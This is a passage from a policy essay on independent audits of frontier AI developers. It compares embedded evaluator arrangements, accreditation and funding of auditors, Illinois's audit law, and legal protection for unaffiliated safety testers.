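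The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far a reader can trust an audit. At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the organisation. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. They say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

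These levels would distinguish the current arrangements more clearly than the word "embedded", which is used for evaluators at both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's work at Anthropic has some features of level 2, because its staff could interview employees and study internal data on how the company does research. A six-week review of selected evaluations at OpenAI seems closer to level 1. Neither could rule out deception, because the company controls much of what the evaluators see.

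Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. An accreditation programme would certify auditors, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" could revoke their certification. This body is modelled on the one that supervises the accountants of US public companies, and the government would have to give final approval to the nonprofit's standards.

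It is not settled who would pay the auditors. If the company being audited pays, a strict auditor may lose the next contract to a lenient one, even under a certification scheme. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and call for urgent work on alternatives. The supervising body could instead collect a levy from all large developers, pay the auditors from it and assign them to companies. This would remove most of the problem, because developers could not reward an auditor for a lenient report.

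Illinois will require audits from 2028, before any of these arrangements exist. Its law SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Annual audits suit matters that change slowly, such as how a company handles safety decisions. They are a poor way to check a particular model, because models can change within months. Anthropic, for example, moved from Claude Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in about five months. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that an audit's conclusions expire when the facts behind them change.

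### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who can end access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's own funders, with free use of models | Anthropic | METR, subject to redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each person | Transluce's own funders; OpenAI covers computing | The pilot ends after six weeks; OpenAI decides on any further access | Transluce, subject to redactions and a ban on results about internal models |
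| US and UK institutes | The government picks the staff, and the developer agrees to let them in | Taxpayers | Either side | Depends on each agreement |
| Evaluators after release under the EU Code | The developer, by published criteria | The evaluator, with free access to the model | The developer, but not in retaliation for findings | The evaluator, normally after no more than 30 business days |
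| Internal platform data under Article 40 | A national regulator | The researcher's own funders | The regulator | The researcher, who must publish |

METR and Transluce refuse payment, which protects them from financial pressure, but both still need companies to give them access. Transluce hopes to begin a broader assessment early in 2027, and OpenAI will decide how much Transluce can see. An evaluator in that position may soften its wording without being asked. Government staff don't face this pressure, but their superiors may want a particular answer for political reasons. A regulator that only selects the evaluators, and leaves the findings to them, would be less exposed to either pressure.

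Company arrangements are by far the fastest. METR's staff had employee-like access at Anthropic about a month after Amodei's pledge, and some had already been working there since August. The SAFE AI Act would probably not place anyone there before 2028. The voluntary programmes are therefore worth keeping while legislatures work, but their speed is not a good argument against a law, because a company can end them just as quickly.

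Specialist nonprofits are probably better than most governments and ordinary auditing firms at testing models for hidden behaviour. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Redactions make tests harder to repeat, so even a very capable evaluator ends up asking readers to trust its results.

Each additional evaluator also creates another place where secrets could leak. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for public models in March and tried to reach internal data in May. It believes they got no sensitive information, and it has since spent more on security. A developer can reasonably require evaluators to work on the developer's devices, as OpenAI does, because this protects the data without giving the developer control over the conclusions.

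A regulator or an auditors' supervisor could also read the unredacted reports and tell the public whether the redacted evidence supports the published findings. This would help with the problem the British MPs ran into, and neither Anthropic nor its competitors would have to publish their secrets.

### Why accreditation does not protect the lone tester

An accredited auditor has permission to examine a company that has agreed to the audit, but accreditation does not protect an outsider who tries an unauthorised jailbreak from an ordinary account. OpenAI could admit accredited auditors every year and still ban unaffiliated researchers for unsolicited safety testing.

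Accreditation would not be a realistic solution for most such people. Auditors who handle a developer's secrets will probably need secure offices, insurance and experts in several fields. These requirements make sense for a firm that reviews a company's training records, but they are far more than anyone needs to check whether a public chatbot gives dangerous advice about fasting. The penetration-testing firm might join a larger auditor as a subcontractor, which Brundage and colleagues would allow. The unaffiliated researcher and the university group's psychologists only want to ask a model questions and publish the answers.

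Accreditation could leave testers without it worse off. A developer with a certified auditor can tell critics that qualified people have already checked its models, and a journalist may give less weight to a finding from someone without a certificate. Lawmakers may also limit legal protection to certified testers because that group is easy to define. Britain's proposed defence for security researchers would reportedly do this.

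Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for both auditing and good-faith safety research, on condition that auditors follow established best practices. That condition is sensible for an auditor with access to model weights. If legislators applied it to everyone, however, a lone tester would have to show that they follow practices that were written for organisations and that AI researchers have not yet agreed on.

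A law could avoid this by treating the two kinds of work separately. It would require accreditation for access to confidential systems, and protect anyone who tests a public model carefully, reports serious failures and stays away from a short list of dangerous subjects. It would have to protect these testers from losing their accounts as well as from lawsuits. Transluce, which has access that most testers will never get, says embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public oversight and supports wider access for other researchers.
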